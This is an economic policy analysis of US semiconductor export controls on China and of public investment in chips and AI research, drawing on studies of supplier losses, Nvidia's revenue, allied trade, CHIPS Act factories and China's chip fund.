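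The controls are no longer the only thing protecting Huawei's home market, because Beijing now rations chip imports. Some American critics of the controls want to sell China more chips so that Huawei loses customers and the revenue that pays for its research. That might have worked in 2022, but as long as Beijing rations imports, Washington can take few customers away from Huawei by issuing more export licences.

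## What do controls cost the country that imposes them?

Many of the chips that Huawei now sells in China replace chips that an American company would have sold. Critics of the controls argue that American chip companies will lose customers, earn less, spend less on research and eventually lose the technical lead that the controls were meant to protect. Many ordinary exporters have lost customers and revenue, but Nvidia has neither cut its research nor lost its technical lead. It more than doubled its research budget in two years while China's share of its sales fell by half. The United States also bears costs outside the chip industry, mainly because China can withhold minerals in retaliation.

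### From a lost customer to less research

A company spends heavily on designing an advanced chip before it sells a single one, while each extra copy is fairly cheap to make. ITIF's *Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive* (2023) rests its case against the controls on these high fixed costs. In simple form:

average cost = design cost ÷ number sold + cost of making one

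Suppose a company spends $2 billion designing a chip that costs $3,000 to make. If it sells a million chips, the average cost is $5,000 each. If an export control cuts those sales by a fifth, the average rises to $5,500. The company then has less profit to spend on its next design, while any foreign rival that picks up the lost customers can spend more on its own.

The argument fails if the company can sell the same chips to someone else. In November 2025 Nvidia's chief executive said that "cloud GPUs", meaning the company's data-centre AI chips, "are sold out" (Nvidia, 2025), and Nvidia still reported supply constraints in its accounts to July 2026. While memory and packaging limit output, a chip that a Chinese company can't buy goes to another customer. Nvidia loses only the extra that the Chinese company might have paid, and American cloud companies gain because they have fewer rivals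 for the chips.

The cost of an export control depends on whether other buyers want the product. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, so when Washington blocked it in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge and, by its own account, was unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. With more warning, it could have used some of the same factory capacity and memory for chips that Americans wanted. A sudden control can therefore cost much more than one that companies have time to plan for.

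Lower profits don't always lead to less research. A company that earns far more than it spends on research can absorb a lost sale by paying its shareholders less.

### American suppliers of listed companies

The best evidence on ordinary exporters comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), by economists at the Federal Reserve and the University of Massachusetts. They identified 732 Chinese organisations that BIS had put on the Entity List or two related lists, then used FactSet, a database of business relationships, to find the American companies that sold to them.

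For 156 of these suppliers, they measured how share prices moved when BIS listed a customer between 2010 and 2022. They estimated how each supplier's shares would normally have moved with the market and counted the difference as the effect of the listing. Over the next 20 days the shares fell by 2.5% more than expected, or $857 million for the average supplier. Multiplying this by the number of suppliers gives the study's best-known figure:

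156 × $857 million ≈ $134 billion

Crosignani and colleagues report that US export controls reduced the market value of affected domestic suppliers by $130 billion. This is a one-time fall, not a yearly loss of sales, and it probably partly reflects investors' fear of further controls.

The companies' accounts show that investors were right to worry. The study compared affected suppliers with other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after. Relative to those exporters, the affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%. Their operating profit fell by a quarter of its average. Banks lent them less and charged them more. Their capital spending didn't change significantly, and the study did not measure research spending. It is therefore evidence that losing a customer lowers profit, but not that lower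 profit leads to less research.

In the three years after a listing, the suppliers didn't make up for their losses with new customers in the United States or allied countries. They also ended 50–75% more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, and started 60–68% fewer new ones with Chinese companies. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the suppliers feared these buyers would resell to a listed company or be listed themselves.

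*CTRL+EXP+DEL* (Basker and Kamal, 2026) found a similar spillover from the 2014 US controls on exports to Russia. Affected American companies exported less of other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell.

These results apply only loosely to AI chips. Most of the affected suppliers in the Federal Reserve study made electronics or industrial machinery, and the accounts end in 2022, the year of the first broad chip controls. Nvidia had little trouble finding other customers after that. The study is a better guide to companies whose Chinese customers can buy something similar from Japan or Europe. It also gives an idea of what Nvidia could face if demand for AI chips weakened.

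### Thirty chip companies

The most reassuring evidence for supporters of the controls is Andreas Schumacher's paper for CSIS, *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* He studied the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a share index of leading chip firms, and compared their research spending in the two years before and after both the 2019 listing of Huawei and the October 2022 controls. He grouped the companies by which measure, if any, their managers had told investors affected them, and used those that named neither as a comparison group.

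After the Huawei listing, research spending rose by about 30% at both the affected companies and the others. Patent filings rose by 21% at the affected companies and 12% at the others. After the 2022 controls, research spending rose by 68% at the affected companies and 27% at the others. Patent offices publish applications after 18 months, so Schumacher couldn't yet count patents for the second period.

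The 68% figure is weak evidence of the controls' effect. BIS had aimed them at the chips and machines used for AI, so the companies they affected were also the ones that gained most from the AI boom, as Schumacher points out. Their research might have grown even faster with Chinese sales. The choice of companies also makes a reassuring result more likely, because he used the index as it stood in September 2024. A company that had shrunk badly after losing its Chinese customers might have dropped out by then.

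The 2019 comparison is fairer because it predates the boom, and it shows no harm to research. But a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 30 companies. Besides finding more innovation at targeted Chinese firms, as described earlier, Anwar and co-authors found less innovation at the American suppliers of the targeted products, according to the literature review in *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026).

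### A model of losing the whole Chinese market

*Decoupling Risks*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), gives much larger figures because it models a complete end to American chip sales in China, which hasn't happened. Technology companies help fund ITIF, a Washington think tank, and some of them would gain from looser controls, so its assumptions deserve a close look.

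The calculation is simple. China bought $151.3 billion of chips in 2024, and American companies supplied 50.7% of them. They spent 17.7% of their revenue on research:

lost sales = 0.507 × $151.3 billion ≈ $77 billion

lost research = 0.177 × $77 billion ≈ $14 billion

That is about a quarter of the $56.2 billion that the American industry spent on research that year. ITIF also expects the industry to have over 80,000 fewer jobs. Five years after the break, American companies would have 38% of the world market instead of 48%.

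The first-year figure is based on the assumptions that American companies sell none of the lost chips elsewhere and that foreign rivals are free to replace them. The second assumption leaves out the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington block many foreign chips too. The model also covers all chips, including the simple ones in cars and washing machines, which the controls mostly don't restrict. In ITIF's mildest case, where listings of individual companies remove 10% of sales to China, American companies lose $7.7 billion in revenue and about $1 billion in research spending.

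ITIF's estimates of who would gain are less reliable than its total. Its figures imply that American companies supply about half of every type of chip that China buys, including $20.1 billion of memory. Micron is the only large American memory maker, and South Korean companies lead that market. The model therefore probably exaggerates how much memory business American companies would lose to Korean ones.

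The least certain assumption is that research spending falls in proportion to revenue. ITIF calls this conservative because companies often cut research more sharply than their sales fall. Nvidia's recent history suggests that, for a company that is growing quickly, the assumption instead overstates the loss of research.

### Nvidia's lost sales

Nvidia reports its revenue by the location of its direct customers' headquarters. The yearly sales figures below come from Nvidia's *Segment Information*, and the research shares come from *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements*. The company's fiscal years end in late January.

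| Period | Total revenue | Revenue from China and Hong Kong | China's share | Research spending | Research as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% | about $9 billion | 14.2% |
| Fiscal 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% | about $13 billion | 9.9% |
| Fiscal 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% | about $19 billion | 8.6% |
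| February–July 2026 | $177.8 billion | $12.4 billion | 7% | $13.4 billion | 7.5% |

Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers doubled in fiscal 2025, while the controls were in force, because it could still sell them the H20 chip. Sales fell after Washington blocked the H20. The remaining billions in sales include gaming chips and other products that need no licence, and an order from a Chinese server maker counts as a sale to China even if the server ends up in Europe.

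Chinese customers would have spent about $49 billion with Nvidia in fiscal 2026 if they had still supplied a fifth of its revenue and everyone else had bought the same amount. Jensen Huang valued the Chinese market at a similar $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's November 2025 earnings call. The $49 billion estimate implies that Nvidia lost about $29 billion of sales that year. If Nvidia had spent 8.6% of those sales on research, its research budget would have been $2.5 billion larger. Even without those sales, the budget grew by more than twice that amount.

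The $29 billion probably overstates what the controls cost Nvidia, because the company had no spare chips and could have supplied China only by selling fewer to other customers. Beijing also caused part of the loss. In the quarter to October 2025, when Washington was willing to license the H20 again, Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth. In its summary, VectorShift attributes the low sales to geopolitics and stronger Chinese competitors.

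Nvidia does not seem to lack money for research. In the three months to July 2026, it spent $7.1 billion on research and returned about $26 billion to shareholders (Nvidia, 2026). A few billion dollars more from China would more likely have gone to share buybacks than to research.

In the third quarter of fiscal 2027, licensed sales to China made up $2.4 billion, or only about 2%, of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue. Even without those sales, the company expects revenue to rise to $130 billion in the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The expected increase is about six times the lost China sales, although the next quarter also has an extra week.

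The cost could rise quickly if the boom ended. Nvidia had promised its suppliers $390 billion by October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier. That equals nine months of revenue at the forecast rate. If American cloud companies cut their orders, Nvidia would have too few buyers for its chips, and the Chinese market would be worth far more to it than it is now. By then, many Chinese developers may have adapted their software to Huawei's chips.

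### Allies' gains and losses

Other countries' exporters can lose sales under American controls or take over sales Americans lose. Bonnet and colleagues, economists at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examined both effects in monthly trade figures from January 2017 to August 2024. They followed 32 categories of chips, machines and materials, and compared the categories covered by four rounds of American controls with the rest.

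American chip exports to China fell by 21%. Exports of chipmaking equipment to China from the other economies in the study rose by 66%, or about $11.5 billion a year, with increases of 139% for the European Union and 65% for Japan. The increases appeared after about eight months and lasted to the end of the data.

| Exporter | Product | Change in exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chips | −21% |
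| United States | Chipmaking equipment | No significant change |
| European Union | Chipmaking equipment | +139% |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment | +65% |
| All non-US exporters studied | Chipmaking equipment | +66% |

American equipment exports didn't fall significantly, so the allied gain was not simply an American loss. Chinese factories were expanding, and they probably hurried to buy Dutch and Japanese machines before those governments tightened their own rules. If so, part of the increase came from sales that would otherwise have happened in later years. Trade figures also count machines by where they ship from, not by who owns the plant that made them, so some of the gains in Asia may be sales by American toolmakers with plants there.

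Some allies lost business. Taiwan's exports of chips and equipment to China fell, which Bonnet and colleagues attribute to its close ties with the American industry. They also cite Ando and co-authors (2024), who found that Japan sold China fewer high-end chips after BIS listed Huawei. Allies therefore have mixed reasons to join the controls, and governments whose companies are taking over American firms' customers have the most to lose by agreeing.

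Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the Federal Reserve study, debated this problem in CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*. His opponent accepted that the controls cost American companies sales but argued that the companies' position relative to foreign rivals matters more. On that view, the worst outcome is for foreign companies to fill the gap, help China catch up and leave American companies facing Chinese competitors around the world. That is a strong argument for acting with allies, and it means a control that only the United States enforces can bring most of the cost and little of the benefit.

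### Enforcement and lawful business

Taxpayers spend little on the controls directly. Congress gave BIS about $191 million for fiscal year 2024 to regulate exports of all kinds, including chips. If the government collected its full 25% share of the $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China in the autumn of 2026, it received about $600 million, or about three times BIS's 2024 budget.

Spending too little on enforcement can cost more than it saves. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took 17 months longer than Nvidia to cut off Megaspeed, and every smuggled chip weakens a policy that has already cost American exporters sales. More inspectors would cost very little compared with those lost sales.

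Companies bear most of the cost of compliance. They check their customers, wait for licences and, as the Federal Reserve study found, give up some buyers they could lawfully have sold to. A badly drafted order can do much more damage. The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models, for example, stopped their sale everywhere. Lawfare describes the lost sales as an "export-control tax" that reached far beyond China.

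### China's retaliation

China buys chips from the United States but supplies many of the minerals that American factories need. In *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis*, an article for the think tank CEPA, Eitel warned that Beijing could use its hold over critical minerals, solar panels and older chips as a weapon.

China's first major response to the controls came in 2023, when it barred the chip company Micron's products from critical infrastructure, officially on security grounds. Micron now plans to stop supplying server chips to China, according to ITIF. A company can therefore lose Chinese customers even for products that American rules allow it to sell.

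That summer China also began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in specialised chips, fibre optics and infrared sensors. In December 2024, a day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned exports of both metals to the United States, along with antimony, which is used in ammunition and flame retardants. In April 2025 it also required licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Carmakers, which use these magnets in electric motors, soon ran short of them.

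The damage is hard to express in dollars, because a missing magnet worth a few dollars can hold up a whole car. It is also hard to tell how much of the damage the chip controls caused. China banned gallium exports almost immediately after a chip rule, but it imposed the April licences in response to American tariffs, and it had used rare earths against Japan in 2010, long before the chip controls. Without the controls, Beijing could still have restricted these exports and would have had other reasons to do so.

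The clearest harm to chip policy came in the autumn of 2025. In late September BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed companies, which would have closed a common way around the list. Ten days later Beijing announced much broader controls on rare earths. After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of October, Washington suspended its chip-related control for a year to keep buying rare-earth magnets, and Beijing suspended its new controls for the same period.

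The United States has since tried to weaken this threat with public money. The Pentagon has given the owner of a California mine a guaranteed ten-year minimum price for some of its rare earths and a purchase commitment for magnets from its planned factory. That deal and the $277 million for USA Rare Earth both support supplies outside China. These projects have other purposes, but part of their cost should be counted as a cost of the controls, because Washington can't restrict chips freely while its own factories depend on Chinese magnets.

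## What has public investment in chips and AI research achieved?

Public investment has brought clearer benefits at home than export controls have. Government research has raised American productivity, and TSMC now makes advanced chips in Arizona. There is much less evidence that this spending gives a country a lasting lead, because rivals can often use the results too.

### Why companies do too little research

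Suppose a company could spend $10 million to find a cheaper way of training AI models. The discovery would be worth $8 million to the company, $12 million to other American firms that copied it and $10 million to firms in China. The company would lose $2 million, so it wouldn't do the research. But the United States would have gained $20 million from $10 million of research, which is the usual argument for the government to pay for it.

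In the same example, the research also gives China $10 million of benefit for free, which matters to a government that wants a lead. If Chinese firms adopted the idea as widely as American firms, the United States would be richer but no further ahead of China. Publication makes this more likely, because Chinese firms can read a paper the day a Californian university posts it online.

The government could keep the results secret to protect the lead, but then American firms outside the project couldn't build on them either, and much of the benefit that justified the spending would be lost.

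### The return to public research

The effects of public research are hard to measure because the benefits arrive years later and governments may spend more when the economy is already doing well. To try to get around these problems, Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, reviewed every significant postwar change in research funding at five federal agencies and looked for those that were largely unexpected and had little to do with the state of the economy. They then tracked productivity for up to 15 years after each one.

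Productivity rose slowly after an increase in civilian research funding, and the effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years. Part of the gain came indirectly, because state and local governments also built more schools, universities and roads. After removing that part, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that 1% more civilian research capital, meaning the accumulated stock of past research, raises business output by about 0.06%. This stock averaged 3.9% of GDP, so a rough version of their calculation is:

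return = 0.06 ÷ 0.039 ≈ 1.5

An extra dollar of research capital would then add about $1.50 a year to output, a return of 150%. Their own estimates range from 140% to 210%, much higher than estimated returns on public infrastructure. They attribute at least a fifth of postwar productivity growth in American business to civilian government research.

Fieldhouse and Mertens found no clear effect from military research within 15 years. Secrecy may be one reason, and another may be that military money goes more to developing products and less to basic science. But their estimates for defence were very imprecise, and they cite work by Moretti and co-authors (2025) which found that defence research benefited private firms across a group of rich countries.

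Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that studies of a single research programme may not be representative of public research in general. Fieldhouse and Mertens avoid that problem by estimating an average return. But most of the extra civilian money went to NASA, followed by the National Institutes of Health, so the return on machine learning research could be much higher or lower than their average.

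A related paper, *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, estimates that if Congress had provided all the money the CHIPS and Science Act authorised for research, American productivity would have been 0.2–0.4% higher after seven years or more. In the peak year, the civilian research would have directly added over $40 billion to output. Congress has provided far less than it authorised, so most of this gain is unlikely to happen.

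These estimates are strong evidence that public research makes the country paying for it richer. They don't show that it widens that country's lead over China, because none of them subtracts what other countries gained from American research.

### What a subsidised chip factory teaches its rivals

Chip factories also share knowledge, though less freely than universities. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) measures this sharing with 17,089 survey responses from companies that bought chips from foundries, the factories that make other firms' designs. The responses covered prices, quantities and the country of production from 2004 to 2019.

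A foundry makes fewer mistakes as it gains experience, so its costs fall. The model counts three kinds of experience:

experience = own output of a chip generation + 0.18 × own output of other generations + 0.14 × other countries' output of the same generation

Unit cost then falls in proportion to experience raised to the power −0.36. Each doubling of experience cuts the cost by about 22%:

1 − 2^−0.36 ≈ 0.22

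A foundry therefore learns about seven times as much from one of its own wafers as from a foreign one. But the rest of the world makes so many wafers that a newcomer can learn a lot from them. Suppose a leading country has made a million wafers of some generation and a follower has made 100,000. A subsidy then helps the leader make another million. Ignoring other generations, the leader's costs fall by 22% and the follower's by 15%, although the follower has spent nothing.

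Goldberg and colleagues think this knowledge travels mainly through shared customers and toolmakers, joint research, licences and engineers who change jobs. If TSMC and ASML improve a process together, ASML may take what it learned to its next customer. Companies can refuse to share, and a country they shut out would learn much less than the average in the model.

The size of this effect depends on why Chinese foundries entered with lower prices than the leaders. In the model, the lower prices are partly a sign that the foundries had learned from others, but early subsidies could also have lowered prices. Followers in other countries also entered with lower prices, so Chinese subsidies are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

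The same model gives a rough measure of subsidies that governments don't disclose. After allowing for wages, quality and the type of chip, production costs were 6.8% lower in Japan than in Taiwan, 6.3% lower in China and 4.3% lower in the United States. Goldberg and colleagues interpret these differences as subsidies and conclude that China's were not unusual for the size of its market, but cheap land or electricity could explain some of the differences. The estimates also leave out memory chips, research grants and everything since 2019, including China's largest chip fund.

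Taiwan is the best example of public investment leading to a lasting advantage. Its government set up TSMC in 1987, and the company now dominates advanced chipmaking. But Taiwan also had access to American technology. In their history of the industry, Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. They have not yet estimated how much any country's subsidies increased its output, so their study is more useful for understanding how subsidies could work than for judging what they have achieved.

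### Chinese subsidies and productivity

Since 2007, companies on China's stock exchanges have had to disclose the cash subsidies they receive. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) uses these disclosures to examine whether the subsidies went to productive companies and whether they raised those companies' productivity. The subsidies grew from a total of $4 billion in 2007 to $29 billion in 2018.

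Less productive companies in China tended to get more subsidies, and their productivity then grew more slowly than that of other firms. Subsidies that officials labelled as support for research or better equipment did no better. Employment rose in the year of the subsidy, but SCCEI's *Do Government Subsidies Promote Productivity Growth in China?*, a Stanford summary of the study, reports that it later declined. Companies may have hired people to qualify for the subsidies.

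The study doesn't prove that the subsidies caused the slow growth, because officials may have given money to firms already in trouble. Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis largely descriptive. The study also covers every industry and counts only direct cash payments, whereas China's national chip fund buys shares.

A wasteful subsidy can still serve a strategic purpose. Branstetter and colleagues cite research by Barwick and co-authors on Chinese shipbuilding. Subsidies there greatly increased output and China's share of the world market but added little to innovation or long-term profits. An economist would call that a poor investment, but a government that wanted its own shipyards in a war might disagree, and Chinese officials could reason the same way about chips.

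### The CHIPS Act's factories

Four years after Congress passed the CHIPS Act, two of the large new factories it supports, both near Phoenix, are making advanced chips. According to Wu and Liu's *Where the CHIPS Fall*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston paper, large-volume production began in late 2024 at TSMC's first factory and in late 2025 at Intel's. TSMC's factory is also contributing to profits, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). This answers an early worry that American costs would make the factory a permanent burden.

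The remaining factories will take longer. *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026) gives the dates for TSMC's second and fifth Arizona factories. *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026) describes a factory the company has proposed in Texas.

| Factory | Chip generation | Stage in late 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
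| TSMC Arizona, first | 4 nm | Running | Late 2024 |
| Intel Arizona, Fab 52 | Intel 18A | Running | Late 2025 |
| TSMC Arizona, second | 3 nm | Installing machines | Second half of 2027 (target) |
| TSMC Arizona, third | – | Machines due September 2027 | – |
| TSMC Arizona, fifth | – | Construction began 4 December | No date |
| Intel Ohio, first | – | Under construction | 2030 or 2031 (planned) |
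| TSMC Texas | 2 nm or better | Proposed | 2031 (planned) |

Intel originally planned to open its Ohio factory in 2025. *CHIPS Act Funding Hits $1.5B Intel Ohio Milestone* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company had finished the basement by May 2026, and that this triggered the first payment to Intel for the site. This is hard to reconcile with GAO's finding that the Commerce Department had already dropped Intel's milestones and released most of the company's funding.

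TSMC began making 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022, so its Arizona site will be almost five years behind on that generation. The site can still contribute to AI chip production because Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a 4-nanometre process. Nvidia and TSMC showed the first Blackwell wafer from Arizona in October 2025. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips use a 3-nanometre process, which the site can't yet run in volume.

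TSMC's Arizona fab also makes many chips that have little to do with the AI race. It is supplying Apple with 100 million a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). Processors made in Phoenix still need memory and packaging. TSMC plans two advanced packaging plants there, but until they open, finished AI chips will depend on factories in Asia, and an attack on Taiwan would still interrupt the supply.

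### How much private money did the subsidies attract?

Reports differ on how much TSMC has promised to invest in Arizona. Stimson (2026), in *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*, reported on 4 December that the company's chief executive had raised the potential total to $365 billion. TSMC says the total is still $265 billion, according to Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab* (2026). Both figures are for spending planned over many years, not money already spent.

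The first part of this investment came before the Act. TSMC announced its Arizona factory in May 2020 and began building in April 2021, 16 months before the subsidies became law in August 2022. TSMC may have expected help, because officials had been negotiating with chipmakers and bills were already before Congress, but the Act was not solely responsible for the project.

The grants are also small beside the later promises. TSMC's $6.6 billion grant is 2.5% of $265 billion. The tax credit could be worth far more. If all $265 billion qualified at the current 35% rate, the credit would come to:

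0.35 × $265 billion ≈ $93 billion

The real amount will be lower, because some costs don't qualify and TSMC must start building by the end of 2026 to claim the credit. It broke ground on the fifth factory less than four weeks before that deadline, without giving a production date. The credit probably influenced the timing, whether or not it changed the decision to build. If Congress lets the credit expire, as Michel wants, companies' plans for 2027 and later will give a better idea of how much it mattered. Even that comparison will be difficult, because tariff threats also push companies to build in America.

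### Jobs near the new factories

Economists have studied jobs more carefully than chip output. Wu and Liu compared employment in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, with a weighted mix of similar counties that had no large chip projects. They estimate that the county had about 26,500 more jobs in 2025 than it would have had without the TSMC and Intel investments. Nearly all of these jobs were in construction, wholesale trade and technical services. Chip manufacturing employment showed no measurable change, because Intel cut jobs while TSMC hired over 3,000 people.

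The grants cost about $550,000 for each additional job, or close to $1 million with the tax credit included. Earlier studies of American stimulus spending found costs of $22,000 to $125,000 a job. The cost per job should fall as more factories open, since Wu and Liu could observe less than a quarter of the promised investment.

Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2026) estimate in *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* that the law created 15,000–16,000 chipmaking jobs nationwide and another 15,000–30,000 in related industries. They compared counties that the Act was likely to affect with other counties, then multiplied the average effect by the number of affected counties. The estimate assumes that the new jobs drew few workers away from other places. They argue that this effect is probably small, but their method can't measure it directly.

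Jobs are a poor measure of whether the Act helps the United States lead in AI. A modern factory is valuable partly because it needs so few workers. But the cost per job does show that chip subsidies are an expensive way to create jobs, though some politicians defend them on those grounds.

### The research that Washington cancelled

The CHIPS Act has achieved least in research, where the economic case for public investment is strongest. The Commerce Department has cancelled awards worth most of the Act's chip research money. The largest was for Natcast's shared laboratories, which would have let many companies use the same results, as economic theory recommends.

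Public research has had high returns, but these laboratories might not have been worth their cost. Fieldhouse and Mertens measured mostly civilian science, with much of the lasting increase going to universities and government agencies, while Natcast's work would have been closer to manufacturing. The newer awards to individual companies may also produce good technology. But a company that owns its results has reason to keep them from other American firms as well as Chinese ones, so the benefits to the wider economy should be smaller.

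### China's chip fund after 12 years

China's national chip fund has helped build companies that its chip industry relies on, including SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and the chip-equipment maker AMEC. But China still has no equal to TSMC or ASML.

The drive has also wasted a lot of money. In 2017 a company called HSMC, supported by a district government, promised to build a factory in Wuhan for 128 billion yuan, or nearly $20 billion. The company collapsed in 2020 without producing a chip. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed group that had bought chip companies with borrowed money, defaulted on its bonds the same year and entered bankruptcy restructuring in 2021. A court later gave its former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for corruption.

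In July 2022, investigators announced inquiries into the national fund's president, Ding Wenwu, and a former head of the firm that managed its investments. Beijing nevertheless raised a third round in 2024 that was slightly larger than the first two together. The government evidently thought having its own chip industry was worth the losses.

It is hard to say how much of the industry's progress came from the fund, because American controls pushed Chinese factories to buy from domestic toolmakers from 2022, just as some of the fund's investments were maturing. The slower progress at the frontier fits the argument by Goldberg and colleagues that subsidies work poorly without foreign technology. China used much the same policies as Taiwan and South Korea, but those two had better access to foreign companies' knowledge because they were American allies.

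### What public computers have delivered

The National AI Research Resource pilot, which gives American researchers computing time, chose its first 35 projects in May 2024, four months after it began. By summer 2025, the pilot had connected more than 400 research teams with computers, data or models, according to the National Science Foundation. It still supplies far less than the government's advisers thought researchers needed, and the money offered for the permanent version is a small fraction of what they recommended.

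Researchers have trained large AI models from scratch on public supercomputers in Europe. In 2022, they used a French state supercomputer to train BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Switzerland trained Apertus on its national supercomputer and released it in 2025. Neither model matched the best commercial models of its time, but researchers can examine the training data and methods of both, which most companies don't allow.

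Counting projects doesn't show how much science the computers added, because some teams would have found chips elsewhere. A better test would compare teams that narrowly won computing time with teams that narrowly missed it. Branstetter and colleagues describe how studies of a Chinese grant fund for small technology firms reached different results with different comparisons. Studies that matched winners with similar companies found more patents and higher productivity among the winners. A study that used the fund's internal records to compare firms on either side of the cut-off found no increase in patents, survival or venture funding.

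Even a successful public computer won't do much to advance frontier AI. Britain's Isambard-AI, for example, has well under 1% of OpenAI's computing power. Public computing is more useful for work that needs fewer chips, such as testing other people's models or inventing better training methods, and for teaching students who may later work at a frontier company.

### Training researchers and letting them in

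Public research funding also helps train researchers. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that increases in civilian research funding led to more doctorates in science and engineering and more working researchers. They also cite Babina et al. (2023), who found that cuts to federal university grants reduced high-tech start-ups and publications. A doctorate takes years, however, so a country can get the same expertise much sooner by admitting people who already have one.

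The United States has relied heavily on immigration for its AI researchers. MacroPolo counted leading AI researchers in 2022 and found that 38% of those at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than the 37% who had earned it in the United States. Immigration also matters for a national lead because an engineer who moves from Beijing to California joins the American workforce and leaves China's, while a published paper can be useful in both countries.

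Engineers can also take what they learn to a rival country. The founders of China's AMEC learned their trade at American toolmakers, and former ASML engineers worked on China's EUV prototype. Admitting foreign engineers therefore carries some risk, but turning them away may make them more likely to work for a rival.

A visa costs taxpayers very little compared with a factory grant. The main obstacles to admitting more skilled workers are political, including worries about espionage and competition for jobs. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on many new H-1B visas, the main type for skilled foreign workers, initially for one year. Large AI companies can easily afford $1 million to hire ten engineers from abroad, but universities and young chip firms, which promotional policy is supposed to help, often can't.

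Restrictions on foreign workers can also delay the factories that subsidies pay for. When TSMC couldn't find enough Americans with the experience to install its machines in Arizona, it brought technicians from Taiwan. Training local workers instead adds years to projects that are already slow.

### How long the money takes to work

| Spending | Example | Time until results |
|---|---|---|
| Public computing | First projects of the US research pilot | 4 months |
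| Chip factory | TSMC's first in Arizona, from groundbreaking to volume production | About 3½ years |
| Chip factory | Intel's Fab 52, from start of construction to volume production | About 4 years |
| Chipmaking machines | China's first immersion lithography machines, from the founding of its chip fund | 12 years |
| Civilian research | Clear effect on American productivity | 8–15 years |

These times are long compared with the pace of AI. At its recent growth rate, the world's AI computing capacity would grow roughly 65-fold in the time TSMC needed to get its first Arizona factory running. A factory that starts construction now will be too late to make chips for the models of 2027 or 2028, though it could make a large difference if chips are still scarce in the 2030s.

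Slow research programmes are also vulnerable to changes of government. A programme that needs eight years to show results will go through two US presidential elections, and the CHIPS Act's research programme lost most of its awards after the first election it faced.

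## When does a country gain by shifting from controls to investment?

A government can restrict chip exports and invest in AI at home at the same time, as the United States does. Shifting from controls to investment therefore benefits a country only if dropping a control brings it something it couldn't otherwise have, such as money, sales, foreign researchers or the goodwill of allies. That gain also has to outweigh the delay that the control was imposing on the rival. The balance depends heavily on when AI will matter most, and much of the disagreement over chips is about that timing.

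### Four positions

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations would restrict chip exports first, because he thinks the United States leads China only in chips. In his view, China already equals or surpasses it in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. He calculated in December 2025 that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in a year than its own factories could make before 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split those chips equally, each could build a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest one running at the time.

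The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, also wants tight controls. Writing for Heritage in *Supercharging China’s AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*, Smith and Burack (2025) argue that the controls were designed to "protect and prolong" the American advantage during a critical period, not to work perfectly or for ever. FDD also expects Beijing to pursue independence whatever Washington sells.

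Nvidia wants the world to run on American chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that this serves the United States best. But in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he also accepted that Americans should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than anyone else.

ITIF shares part of this position in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*. It supports keeping AI chips from China's military but opposes cutting off the whole Chinese market, because it doubts that American customers alone can fund each new generation of chips. It would also keep the allied restrictions on advanced chipmaking machines, which it considers much easier to control than the chips themselves. Its case for selling the H20 is weaker than it looks, because it calls the chip comparable to the H100, which can do almost seven times as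 much arithmetic per second.

A third group gives priority to building at home. After Washington blocked the H20 chip in April 2025, Benjamin Jensen argued in CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* that denying technology to a rival is "a delaying action at best". He listed five priorities: an immigration system that keeps foreign graduates, better science teaching, shared supercomputers, faster use of AI in government, and more public research. He objects to relying on controls but doesn't call for abolishing them. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a race looking backwards* (2026) goes further and opposes new controls on chipmaking machines, arguing that each one makes China more determined to do without American suppliers.

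CNAS's *Promote and Protect America's AI Advantage* (2025) argues for doing both, since it considers chip controls important but insufficient. It recommends faster permits for power and data centres at home, and research to make AI reliable. Its proposals for protection focus more on theft than on exports, because a spy who copies a finished model gets the benefit of hundreds of millions of dollars of chips and talent without paying for them.

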